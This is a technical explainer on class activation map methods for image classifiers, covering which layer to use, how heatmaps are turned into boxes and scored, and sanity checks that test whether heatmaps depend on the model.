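The receptive fields follow from the filter sizes in the usual PyTorch version of the network. A filter three cells wide widens the field by twice the spacing between its input cells, and that spacing doubles each time the network halves the grid. By the last stage the field is wider than the image, so nearly every pixel can affect even the top-left cell.

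A cell still corresponds roughly to the pixels beneath it, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, and pixels near the centre of its receptive field tend to have the most influence because more paths lead from them to the cell. But this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a row of four cells holds [5, 0, 0, 0], and each of the next three layers has a filter that copies the value of the left-hand neighbour. The last layer then holds [0, 0, 0, 5]. An exact map of that layer highlights the fourth cell, although the evidence came from the pixels under the first. A trained network is unlikely to move evidence this neatly, but its architecture allows it to move evidence some distance.

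A 7 × 7 map has only 49 numbers, which the program spreads over 50,176 pixels. If one cell has the value 1 and its neighbour 0, bilinear interpolation makes the heat fade evenly over the 32 pixels between their centres. A contour drawn at 0.5 falls halfway between those centres, wherever the outline of a dog in the image is. If the contour seems to follow the dog's back, the match is partly luck. Showing the cells as plain squares avoids this false impression.

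How much the coarseness matters depends on the question. *Poly-CAM* includes maps of a ResNet50 trained to spot abnormal bone X-rays. The network's last grid has 10 × 10 cells for 320-pixel images. The model labelled two X-rays as abnormal although only one showed a fracture, and it seemed to rely mostly on the plaster cast. A coarse map is enough to reveal a mistake like that. On another X-ray, the hot area covered a bone fragment and an irregularity in the bone's surface but spread far beyond them, so a doctor couldn't tell which details had influenced the model.

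Enlarging the input can give a finer grid while still using the last layer. A 448-pixel image gives ResNet-50 a last grid of 14 × 14 cells. Objects then cover twice as many cells in each direction as they did in training, which may change the prediction, so the prediction is worth checking.

### The same image at four layers

*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) mapped the class "magpie" at all four stages of a ResNet-50 for one photograph of a magpie sitting on a rod. At stages 4 and 3, the maps highlighted only the bird. At stage 2, some heat also appeared on the rod, and at stage 1 the map clearly highlighted both the bird and the rod.

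They suggest that magpies in ImageNet often sit on branches, so the early layers don't yet separate the bird from its perch. There may be a simpler explanation. Their method, like Grad-CAM, gives each channel one weight for all positions. A channel that detects long dark edges would be active on both the tail and the rod, so it would highlight both even if the rod added nothing to the score. The heatmaps can't show which explanation is right, and covering the rod and running the model again would be better evidence.

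Lee and colleagues, who developed Relevance-CAM, also measured how well the maps overlapped the box around the object in 2,000 correctly classified photographs. The score is the area shared by the map and the box divided by their combined area.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
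| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At the last stage, the methods had the same overlap to two decimal places. Moving Grad-CAM back one stage reduced its overlap by a third.

These scores measure localisation, but Grad-CAM also does worse at earlier layers in pixel-removal tests. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeVil*, ran Grad-CAM at three depths of a ResNet50. The insertion score fell from 0.763 at the last layer to 0.677 and then 0.593 at the two earlier layers, where the deletion score was also worse.

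They mainly aimed to describe features in words, which gives some idea of what changes with depth. They trained a network to translate the features of a frozen image model into input for a language model, which then wrote a description. For a picture of a zebra, the last layer matched the word "zebra", a middle layer "animal" and an early layer "pattern". They also compared the descriptions of the central cell with crops of different sizes from the middle of the image. Descriptions from the early layer most often matched a crop of 64 × 64 pixels, while those from the last layer matched the full image best.

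The last layer isn't always the best, though. *Poly-CAM* reports insertion minus deletion for maps made from single layers, whose channel weights come from showing and hiding parts of the image. On VGG16, the last layer did best, at 0.42 against 0.39 for the layer one stage earlier. On ResNet50, the last layer scored 0.33, below the 14 × 14 layer (0.39) and the 28 × 28 layer (0.37) but above the 56 × 56 layer (0.27). These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Dani and colleagues, because the test settings differ. Still, they suggest that Grad-CAM's decline one stage before the end comes more from its weights than from the features there.

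### LayerCAM: a separate gradient at each position

The gradient combines the slopes of all the layers between the target layer and the score. Each ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, and a small change in the image can switch it, so the gradient becomes noisier as the number of ReLUs between the target layer and the score grows. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a tench, a fish. At stage 4, the three channels with the largest Grad-CAM weights all picked out the fish. At the earlier stage 3, the weights were noisy and nearly flat, and even the top-weighted channel did not pick it out.

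Averaging the gradients also distorts the heatmap more in early layers, because their channels respond to simple patterns that appear throughout an image. Suppose a channel detects stripes and has activations [[2, 0], [0, 2]], with a tiger at the top left and a striped deckchair at the bottom right. Later layers combine the stripes with their surroundings, so the gradient of the "tiger" score is 0.6 at the tiger, −0.4 at the deckchair and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.05, so Grad-CAM produces [[0.1, 0], [0, 0.1]] and gives the deckchair the same heat as the tiger.

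Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted to locate objects more precisely than the last layer allows. Their method keeps the positive gradient at each position and uses it as that cell's own weight:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k} \right) \odot A^k \right)$$

In the example, LayerCAM gives [[1.2, 0], [0, 0]], with heat only on the tiger. HiResCAM gives the same map. The two can differ when there are several channels, because LayerCAM drops negative gradients, as Grad-CAM++ does. For the same reason, LayerCAM doesn't reproduce the exact CAM at the last layer of a ResNet-50 either.

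In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues applied several methods at the end of the first stage of four networks. They scored the maps with ARCC, which combines a pixel-removal test with measures of compactness and self-consistency (higher is better). LayerCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ on all four networks, for example 0.52 versus 0.37 on ResNet18.

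Keeping a gradient for every position also keeps its noise, which averaging would partly smooth out. *Poly-CAM* measured how much each map can change under tiny random changes to the image. On ResNet50, the value was 0.059 for LayerCAM with several layers combined and 0.021 for Grad-CAM at the last layer. Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution maps can amplify noise if they are only weakly tied to the class.

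### Relevance-CAM: dividing the score instead of differentiating it

Relevance-CAM avoids gradients but still needs only one forward pass and one pass backwards through the network. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with an amount of relevance at the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, an input $i$ with activation $x_i$ receives

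$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_h x_h w^+_{hj}} R_j$$

where $w^+_{ij}$ is the connection's weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 has two inputs, one with activation 2 and weight 1, the other with activation 1 and weight 4. Their products are 2 and 4, so they receive relevances of 2 and 4. An input with a negative weight receives nothing.

When the relevance reaches the target layer, the method adds up each channel's relevance over all positions and uses the total as the channel weight:

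$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij}, \qquad L = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k$$

This works better than Grad-CAM in early layers because each step divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their activation. A ReLU near its threshold has little activation to pass on, so it receives little relevance, whereas a gradient can change abruptly there.

The starting relevance values also make the map a comparison between classes. Lee and colleagues give the target class its own logit as relevance and split the negative of that amount equally among all the other classes, so channels that help every class tend to cancel out. Grad-CAM usually explains a single logit, so part of the difference between the two methods' maps may come from the target score.

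One test kept only the hottest half of the pixels and measured how much the model's confidence fell. At stage 2 of ResNet-50, it fell by 39.02% with Relevance-CAM and 74.91% with Grad-CAM. At the last stage, the drops were 21.53% and 23.13%. Relevance-CAM doesn't make every early layer usable, however. At the third pooling layer of VGG16, confidence fell by 72.25% with Relevance-CAM and 85.43% with Grad-CAM.

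Lee and colleagues conclude from such maps that even the first stage of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific information. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the stage 1 maps for the two classes covered different animals. They point out that one weight per channel couldn't separate the animals unless some channels responded to only one of them. That is correct, but a channel that detects stripes would be enough, and it would also respond to a striped shirt. Stage 1 has receptive fields of 35 pixels, so its channels more plausibly detect stripes than zebras.

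### Poly-CAM: coarse heat, fine detail

Some methods combine several layers instead of choosing one. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies early and late feature maps to filter out background noise. *Spatial Attention-based Multi-layer Fusion Method For High-Quality Class Activation Maps* (Zhang, Zhang and Shao, 2024) combines layers using weights for positions as well as channels. A program can also set each layer's share from its gradients and activations, so the mixture may differ from one image to the next.

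*Poly-CAM* begins with the map of the last layer and refines it one stage at a time. If $M_l$ is the ordinary map of layer $l$ after ReLU, the refined map is

$$P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(M_l) \odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1})$$

where "up" enlarges the coarser map to the finer grid. LNorm divides each value by the average of its block, meaning the cells that share one cell of the coarser grid.

Suppose two neighbouring coarse cells have heats of 0.8 and 0.2. The finer map has values of 3, 1, 0 and 0 in the first block and 30, 10, 0 and 0 in the second, perhaps because the background there has strong edges. Dividing each block by its average, 1 or 10, turns both into 3, 1, 0 and 0. If we ignore the smoothing between blocks, multiplying by the coarse heats gives 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0 in the first block and 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0 in the second. Each block keeps its average heat, so the late layer determines which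 areas matter and the early layer only determines where the heat falls within them. Without LNorm, the maps shrank to high-contrast details such as eyes and beaks.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the five-layer version that combines showing and hiding scored 0.46 for insertion minus deletion on VGG16, compared with 0.40 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet50 the scores were 0.39 and 0.35. ResNet50's 14 × 14 layer alone, with the same kind of weights, also scored 0.39, so the other four layers made the heatmap sharper without improving the score. They also add a lot of computation, because the five layers have about 3,900 channels and each channel needs two forward passes, one with its region shown and one with it hidden.

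### RefineCAM: multiplying the maps

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues propose, needs nothing beyond the finished maps of an existing method. It enlarges the maps of the chosen layer $l$ and of every deeper layer in a list to the size of the image, multiplies them pixel by pixel and rescales the result:

$$L^{\mathrm{refined}}_l = \prod_{l' \geq l} L_{l'}$$

The method multiplies the maps from each layer, so a pixel stays hot only if it is hot in all of them. With four layers, a pixel at 0.9 in each map ends up at 0.66 before rescaling, and one at 0.5 ends up at 0.06. Noise that appears in only one map largely disappears, but so does real evidence that is missing from one map, because a single zero makes the product zero. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover regions that the original maps omit.

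They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each arrow in the table goes from the ARCC score for the map at the end of the first stage to the score for the refined version. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that also shrinks its grid in stages, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a recent convolutional network.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
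| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Refinement helped in 13 of the 20 cases. It hurt Guided Grad-CAM on every network, and on Swin-Tiny it hurt every method except Score-CAM. A likely reason is that one bad map spoils the product of the maps. Gradient-based maps also did badly on transformers in the DD-CAM experiment, where Score-CAM did well.

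Even where refinement improved the average, results varied widely between images. For Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18, the standard deviation across images was 0.29 before refinement and 0.31 after, about twice the average gain of 0.14. Refinement therefore may not improve the map for a given image.

The table also compares refined maps with unrefined ones from the first stage, which few people would use, so it doesn't show whether a refined map is better than an ordinary one from the last layer. Part of the gain may reflect contrast. In a smaller test, on 100 images, Domeniconi and colleagues also tried taking the fourth root of the product, which makes the map less concentrated. The score for Grad-CAM++ was 0.57 with the root and 0.63 without it. The root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the difference can only come from how concentrated the map is.

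### A procedure for choosing and reporting the layer

1. **Start with the last output that still has a grid.** Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, describes the last convolutional layer as the usual choice for Grad-CAM. In a ResNet, it is better to take the output of the whole last block, after the block has added its own input and applied ReLU. The last convolution inside the block comes before those steps, so Grad-CAM doesn't reproduce CAM there. CLIP's transformer version needs a different starting point.
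2. **Fix the layer before looking at the images of interest.** Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever map looks most sensible. If a removal test is to decide between layers, run it on a separate set of images.
3. **Make a second map one stage earlier,** usually on a 14 × 14 grid, with the same target score. HiResCAM or LayerCAM is a better choice than Grad-CAM here. Go on to 28 × 28 only if the question concerns small details, and don't rely on a 56 × 56 map alone.
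4. **Compare the maps on the coarser grid.** Average the finer map within each coarse cell first, so that a difference in sharpness doesn't count as a disagreement.
5. **Test the details.** If both maps highlight the same area, the finer one suggests which part of it matters. Cover that part and run the model again. If the maps highlight different areas, publish both and don't claim that the model relied on either until a covering test supports it.
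6. **Use a fused map as an addition.** Show the single-layer maps next to it, since a product can hide the fact that one layer disagreed with the rest.
7. **Report the settings.** Give the exact name of the layer, the input size, the grid size and the method of enlargement. For a fused map, list all the layers and the rule that combined them. For a set of images, also state how often the hottest region moved when the layer changed.

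## Turning a heatmap into a box and scoring it

Getting a box from a heatmap requires a threshold for how hot a pixel must be to count as part of the object. The choice of threshold can affect the score more than the method that made the map. It matters most in weakly supervised object localisation, where a network learns only from image labels such as "robin" but must also locate the robin.

### The procedure, with one map and three thresholds

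The appendix to *gScoreCAM*, a paper on heatmaps for CLIP, describes the usual way to turn a heatmap into a box. Scoring the box takes one more step.

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.
2. Keep the pixels whose value reaches the threshold $\tau$.
3. Find the connected regions among them.
4. Draw the tightest box around each region and keep the largest.
5. Divide the area that this box shares with the annotated box by the area that the two cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and most benchmarks count 0.5 or more as a hit.

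Suppose a map of a bird, divided by its maximum, looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 1.0 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bird's head is in the second column and its body in the third and fourth. The annotated box covers those columns in the two middle rows, six cells in total. For simplicity, the boxes below are drawn along the cell edges instead of on the enlarged map.

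| Threshold | Cells in the predicted box | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | miss |
| 0.2 | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | hit |
| 0.1 | 16 | 6/16 = 0.38 | miss |

The effect of a threshold also depends on the normalisation rule. If the program maps the minimum to 0 as well as the maximum to 1, the cells at 0.3 become 0.22 and the cell at 0.2 becomes 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 gives exactly the annotated box.

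### BoxAcc and MaxBoxAccV2

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, define BoxAcc as the share of the $N$ test images in which the predicted box overlaps the annotated box $B_n$ well enough:

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ \mathrm{IoU}\left( \mathrm{box}_n(\tau), B_n \right) \geq \delta \right]$$

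$\delta$ is the required overlap, and the bracket equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. MaxBoxAcc is the highest BoxAcc that any single threshold achieves across all the images, with $\delta$ set to 0.5. It uses the map for the correct class, even if the classifier predicted another one. The older top-1 localisation score also requires a correct prediction, so a better classifier can raise it without any improvement in the maps.

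MaxBoxAccV2 averages the results for overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using the best heatmap threshold for each. In the example, the two-cell box would pass only at 0.3. The newer measure also uses the best-fitting box from all connected regions, so it doesn't assume that the object produced the largest one. This favors maps with many scattered regions, because each region is another chance to match the object.

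For datasets with object masks, Choe and colleagues use PxAP, the area under the pixel precision-recall curve across all thresholds. If the bird filled its six cells exactly, the example map would have a perfect PxAP, because every bird cell is hotter than every background cell.

### A tuned threshold or Otsu's

Otsu's method sets a threshold for each image without using any annotated boxes. It splits the map's values into two groups so that the values within each group vary as little as possible. In the example, it cuts between 0.4 and 0.6, which separates the bird's head from everything else, so the resulting box covers only the head and counts as a miss.

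On average, though, Otsu's method may lower IoU only slightly. *gScoreCAM* compares it with a single threshold tuned on annotated training images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Across ten combinations of heatmap method and model, the mean IoU was 11.49% with Otsu's method and 11.67% with the tuned threshold. The largest drop was 1.25 points, and four of the ten combinations scored higher with Otsu's method.

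Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, are much more critical of Otsu's method. When they used no boxes, choosing the trained model by its classification accuracy and the threshold by Otsu's method, plain CAM scored 29.37% on the bird dataset CUB. When they used boxes for both choices, it scored 70.40%. Because the comparison changes how both the model and the threshold are chosen, it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from Otsu's method. Choosing a model by classification accuracy can itself produce poor boxes, since in their training runs localisation peaked early and then declined while classification was still improving.

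They also object that MaxBoxAcc tunes its threshold on the boxes of the test images, which a real user wouldn't have. They are right in principle, but the effect is small for plain CAM, and having some boxes matters far more than which images they come from. Tuning the threshold on separate annotated images instead lowered CAM's score from 70.40% to 69.20% on CUB and from 64.06% to 63.88% on ImageNet.

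Murtaza and colleagues propose replacing the human boxes with automatic ones. Boxes from a region proposal network, which finds likely objects of any kind, gave 68.93% on CUB, and boxes from CLIP heatmaps gave 67.98%. Selective Search, which groups similar neighbouring pixels and needs no training, gave 22.79%. The proposal network had learned from human boxes in other datasets, so it still depends on human annotation. The CLIP boxes are more interesting because the team made them by thresholding heatmaps with Otsu's method.

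### What remained of the progress over CAM

After 2015, many researchers tried to make heatmaps cover whole objects, often by hiding parts of the objects during training. Hide-and-Seek removes random patches from the training images. ACoL erases the hottest region from the feature maps, so that a second classifier has to find other evidence. CutMix pastes patches from one photograph into another. By 2019, the best reported top-1 localisation accuracy had risen from CAM's 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB.

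Choe and colleagues found that much of this apparent progress came from the evaluation. Hide-and-Seek chose its threshold from a few example results. Several papers had compared settings on the test images, which amounts to tuning on the test boxes. The papers also used different combinations of network and dataset, so their numbers were hard to compare.

They therefore tested CAM and five later methods again on three networks and three datasets. For each method, they tried 30 random settings and chose the best using a separate set of annotated images, which was the same for every method. For ImageNet, this set had ten images per class, or 10,000 in total. The table shows scores averaged over the three networks, using MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and CUB and PxAP for OpenImages.

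| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best later method on that dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained directly on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| Centred Gaussian | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

No later method improved much on CAM across all three datasets. Hide-and-Seek had the best overall average, 0.2 points above CAM.

The centred Gaussian is a round blob of heat placed in the middle of every image, regardless of its content. Its box is still a hit for 52.5% of ImageNet photographs, because photographers tend to put their subject in the centre. CAM scores only 11 points higher, less than a quarter of the possible improvement. On CUB, about two thirds of the training runs with random settings did worse than the Gaussian. A localisation result is therefore hard to judge unless the paper also reports this baseline.

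The row for the network trained on the annotated images shows that training a model on a few boxes per class gives better boxes than using them to tune a heatmap. This doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an existing classifier, but it weakens the case for using heatmaps to detect objects with little annotation.

An extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), repeats the test with MaxBoxAccV2. CAM had the best average score of the weakly supervised methods across the three datasets, and the Gaussian scored 48.9% on ImageNet. Normalising the maps by their maximum alone, instead of by minimum and maximum, raised CAM's ImageNet score from 62.4% to 63.5%, a larger gain than the 0.2 points achieved by the best later method. The CutMix paper describes one of these rules but its published code uses the other, so a one-point difference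 between two papers may be due entirely to normalisation.

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) also found that the choice of rule affects the score. A rule based on a percentile of the map's values raised a CutMix model's average score on CUB from 78.22% to 79.19%, but made the results on OpenImages worse for every network.

### What has changed since 2020

SAT, a 2023 transformer-based method, improves on CAM much more on the bird dataset CUB than on ImageNet. When Murtaza and colleagues used boxes for tuning, SAT scored 92.14% on CUB, compared with 70.40% for CAM on a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, SAT scored 70.12% and CAM 64.06%. SCM, another transformer-based method, scored 91.56% on CUB but only 61.76% on ImageNet, below CAM.

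These comparisons change the network along with the method, and the network may account for most of the gain on birds. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) applied plain CAM to RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large filters, and got a MaxBoxAcc of 90.99% on CUB, compared with 73.2% for CAM on a ResNet. They attribute the improvement to RepLKNet's feature maps, which cover whole birds.

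Taking the first principal component of RepLKNet's features as the map, much as Eigen-CAM does, gave an even better result without using a class. It scored 93.6%, slightly above the best earlier result for a convolutional network. Its threshold was chosen less strictly than CAM's, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, a map that ignores the class can evidently do very well on this dataset, where nearly every photograph has one obvious bird.

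### Why the heat stays on the most distinctive part

A classifier may need only the hen's head, as in the earlier example. *CREAM* (2022) points out that the less distinctive parts of an object can have about the same activation values as the background. Lowering the threshold to include the hen's body would then include background as well.

Choe and colleagues show that a threshold can fail to separate an object from its background even with a perfect model of how each part of an image relates to the class. Suppose the probability of "duck" is 90% given a duck's head, 50% given water and 30% given a duck's feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A threshold can separate the duck from the background only if every part of the duck is stronger evidence for "duck" than anything around it. Changing the heatmap formula can't solve this problem. Choe and colleagues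 suggest adding training images of water without ducks, which would make water weaker evidence.

In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) find three causes in the calculation itself.

**Average pooling can make the heatmap favour small regions.** In one published example, a channel for a bird's head and a channel for its body have similar peaks, 64.7 and 59.2. The head is small, so its average over the whole grid is 2.5, while the body's is 9.9. Training gives the channels weights of 0.04 and 0.01, so their contributions to the logit are nearly equal, at 0.100 and 0.099. But the heatmap multiplies these weights by the activation at each position instead of the average. The head peaks at 64.7 × 0.04 = 2.6 and the body at 59.2 × 0.01 = 0.6, so a threshold at 30% of the maximum removes the body.

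This map is still a correct breakdown of the logit, because the share from the bird's head comes from fewer cells. It is misleading only about the bird's size. Bae and colleagues replace the average over all cells with an average over only those whose activation exceeds a set fraction of the channel's maximum, so a small region no longer needs a large weight. This change requires retraining the network, and the map no longer averages to the logit because each channel has its own divisor.

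**Negative weights lower the heatmap's values on parts of the object.** A channel that responds to cats' bodies may have a negative weight for "dog", but it also responds to dogs' bodies because they look similar, so it lowers the values there. Bae and colleagues made separate maps from the positively and negatively weighted channels and found that both overlapped the annotated boxes to almost the same degree. To fix the problem, they set negative weights to zero, which, like ReLU, suits finding objects better than explaining a score.

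How much this cause matters depends on the network. In Yasuki and Taki's ImageNet tests on ConvNeXt, maps made only from negatively weighted channels scored 61.2%, about the same as the 61% for maps made from positively weighted ones. On RepLKNet, the negative maps scored 7.4% and the positive maps 60.1%. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second output branch to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to produce the maps, and reports that removing negative weights generally still improves localisation on ImageNet.

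**The threshold depends on the maximum.** If the hottest cell in the 4 × 4 example had a value of 3 instead of 1, a threshold of 20% of the maximum would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the box would shrink from eight cells to two even though the other cells were unchanged. Bae and colleagues instead use 35% of the map's 90th percentile. In the example, this percentile is 0.5 whether the peak is 1 or 3, so the threshold stays at 0.175 and the box keeps its eight cells.

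The tests of the remedies used VGG16 and the map for the true class. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5.

| | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM | 53.68% | 59.65% |
| Average over active cells only | 64.10% | 62.38% |
| No negative weights | 64.30% | 60.44% |
| Percentile threshold | 65.90% | 62.08% |
| All three | 80.72% | 62.68% |

The gain of 27 points on CUB is partly due to a weak baseline. Plain CAM's 53.68% is below the centred Gaussian's 59.7%, and Choe and colleagues got 71.1% from plain CAM on the same type of network by tuning the threshold and training settings. On OpenImages, where PxAP doesn't depend on a threshold, the three remedies together added between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The remedies seem to help, but probably by much less than 27 points.

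### Heatmaps as seeds for segmentation

Weakly supervised segmentation goes further and tries to label every pixel. The hot pixels of a CAM serve as a seed, a first guess at the object's mask. Researchers refine these masks and use them to train a segmentation network. They usually score the result by mean IoU, which compares predicted and annotated pixels for each class and averages over the classes.

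A seed that covers only the head can train the second network to segment only heads, so coverage matters even more here than for boxes. *Region-CAM* (2025) is an attempt to make the maps cover object regions more accurately for such tasks. Eshghi and colleagues describe other methods that use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model for outlining objects, while training the classifier that produces the maps. This can improve the masks, but the outlines then partly reflect SAM's own training. Eshghi and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across tasks. A segmentation score, a top-1 localisation score on CUB and a box score for CLIP prompts measure different things.

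### Chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test than photographs of birds, because a finding can be small, faint or in several places at once. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings as the reference, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree with it. The study measured IoU and the hit rate, which is how often the hottest point falls inside the outline.

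Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident.

Heatmaps from newer methods can overlap more with radiologists' marks than Grad-CAM heatmaps do, but even DD-CAM's overlap was only about a quarter in the X-ray test by Khadka and colleagues.

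The coarse grid causes part of the difficulty. Suppose a finding is 20 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and a 7 × 7 map has a single hot cell centred on it. After bilinear enlargement, a threshold at half the maximum gives a box 32 pixels wide. The IoU is 400/1024 = 0.39, which counts as a miss. At 20% of the maximum, the box is about 51 pixels wide and the IoU falls to 0.15. The hit rate would count the same map as correct, so it is the fairer measure of whether a coarse map points to a small finding at all.

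## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

Testing whether a heatmap is faithful to the model involves changing the model or the image. Replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers should usually change the heatmap. Removing the hot part of the image should lower the target score. Scores for how well a heatmap matches a bounding box can't show whether the model used the highlighted region.

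Overlap is even weaker evidence when the network was trained to produce it. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) train networks with an extra reward for Grad-CAM heat inside the object's mask. On photographs of pets, a ResNet-18 trained this way had an IoU of 67.1%, compared with 2.5% when the reward used rough regions derived from CLIP. The heat falls on the pet because the network was trained to put it there, so Hundal and colleagues measure faithfulness separately.

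### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that an edge detector can outline a bird convincingly without using any model. A convincing outline is therefore no evidence that a heatmap depends on the model, so the paper proposes two tests for this dependence.

The first test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. A new heatmap is made after each step, until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. A variant randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that a layer's trained weights can also be shuffled instead of replaced with new ones.

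The second test randomises the training data by shuffling the labels. It trains a new network until the network has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. The new network does no better than chance on unseen images. If both networks give the same map for a handwritten zero, the map can't be showing what the normal network learned about zeros.

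Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Grad-CAM's channel weights are averaged gradients through the head, so randomising the head changes them. For example, the channels [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with classifier weights of 1 and −1, give the map [[4, 0], [0, −2]]. If randomisation changes the weights to −0.5 and 2, the map becomes [[−2, 0], [0, 4]], and the heat moves to the opposite corner.

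Guided Grad-CAM fails the randomisation test because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, whose output hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The same feathers and outlines still appear wherever some Grad-CAM heat remains, so a viewer could mistake fine detail from an untrained network for something the network had learned.

Whether a method passes can depend on how similarity is measured. The Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures. The result can also depend on whether the comparison includes the signs of the values. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high when Adebayo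 and colleagues ignored the signs. It is therefore better to compare maps from CAM methods before ReLU removes the negative values.

### Why passing is not enough

A program that ignores the model and draws fresh random noise every time would pass the parameter test easily, because no two of its maps are alike. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show why SSIM rewards this. One of its factors is

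$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance near zero, which makes the factor tiny and the maps count as very different. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so plain gradient maps have an advantage in this test. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but much better when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured the effect on the prediction.

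Passing also doesn't show that the heatmap highlights the right region. Grad-CAM depends on the weights, yet in the masked-network experiment it highlighted a band that the network could not use.

### Why failing is not always fatal

A heatmap may also legitimately stay much the same after weights are randomised, because it still depends on activations that haven't changed. In the two-channel example, random weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give [[1.2, 0], [0, 0.2]]. The top-left cell remains the hottest because its activation is larger, and the two empty cells stay at zero whatever the weights are. When Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of a VGG-16 above layer 12, a lake and a patch of grass stayed cold on the map because the layers below hardly responded to them.

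Randomising a layer sometimes barely changes the model's output. In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its output, so most of the signal can bypass a randomised layer. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's 1000 logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful map should then stay similar too, so it is worth recording how much both the logits and the map changed.

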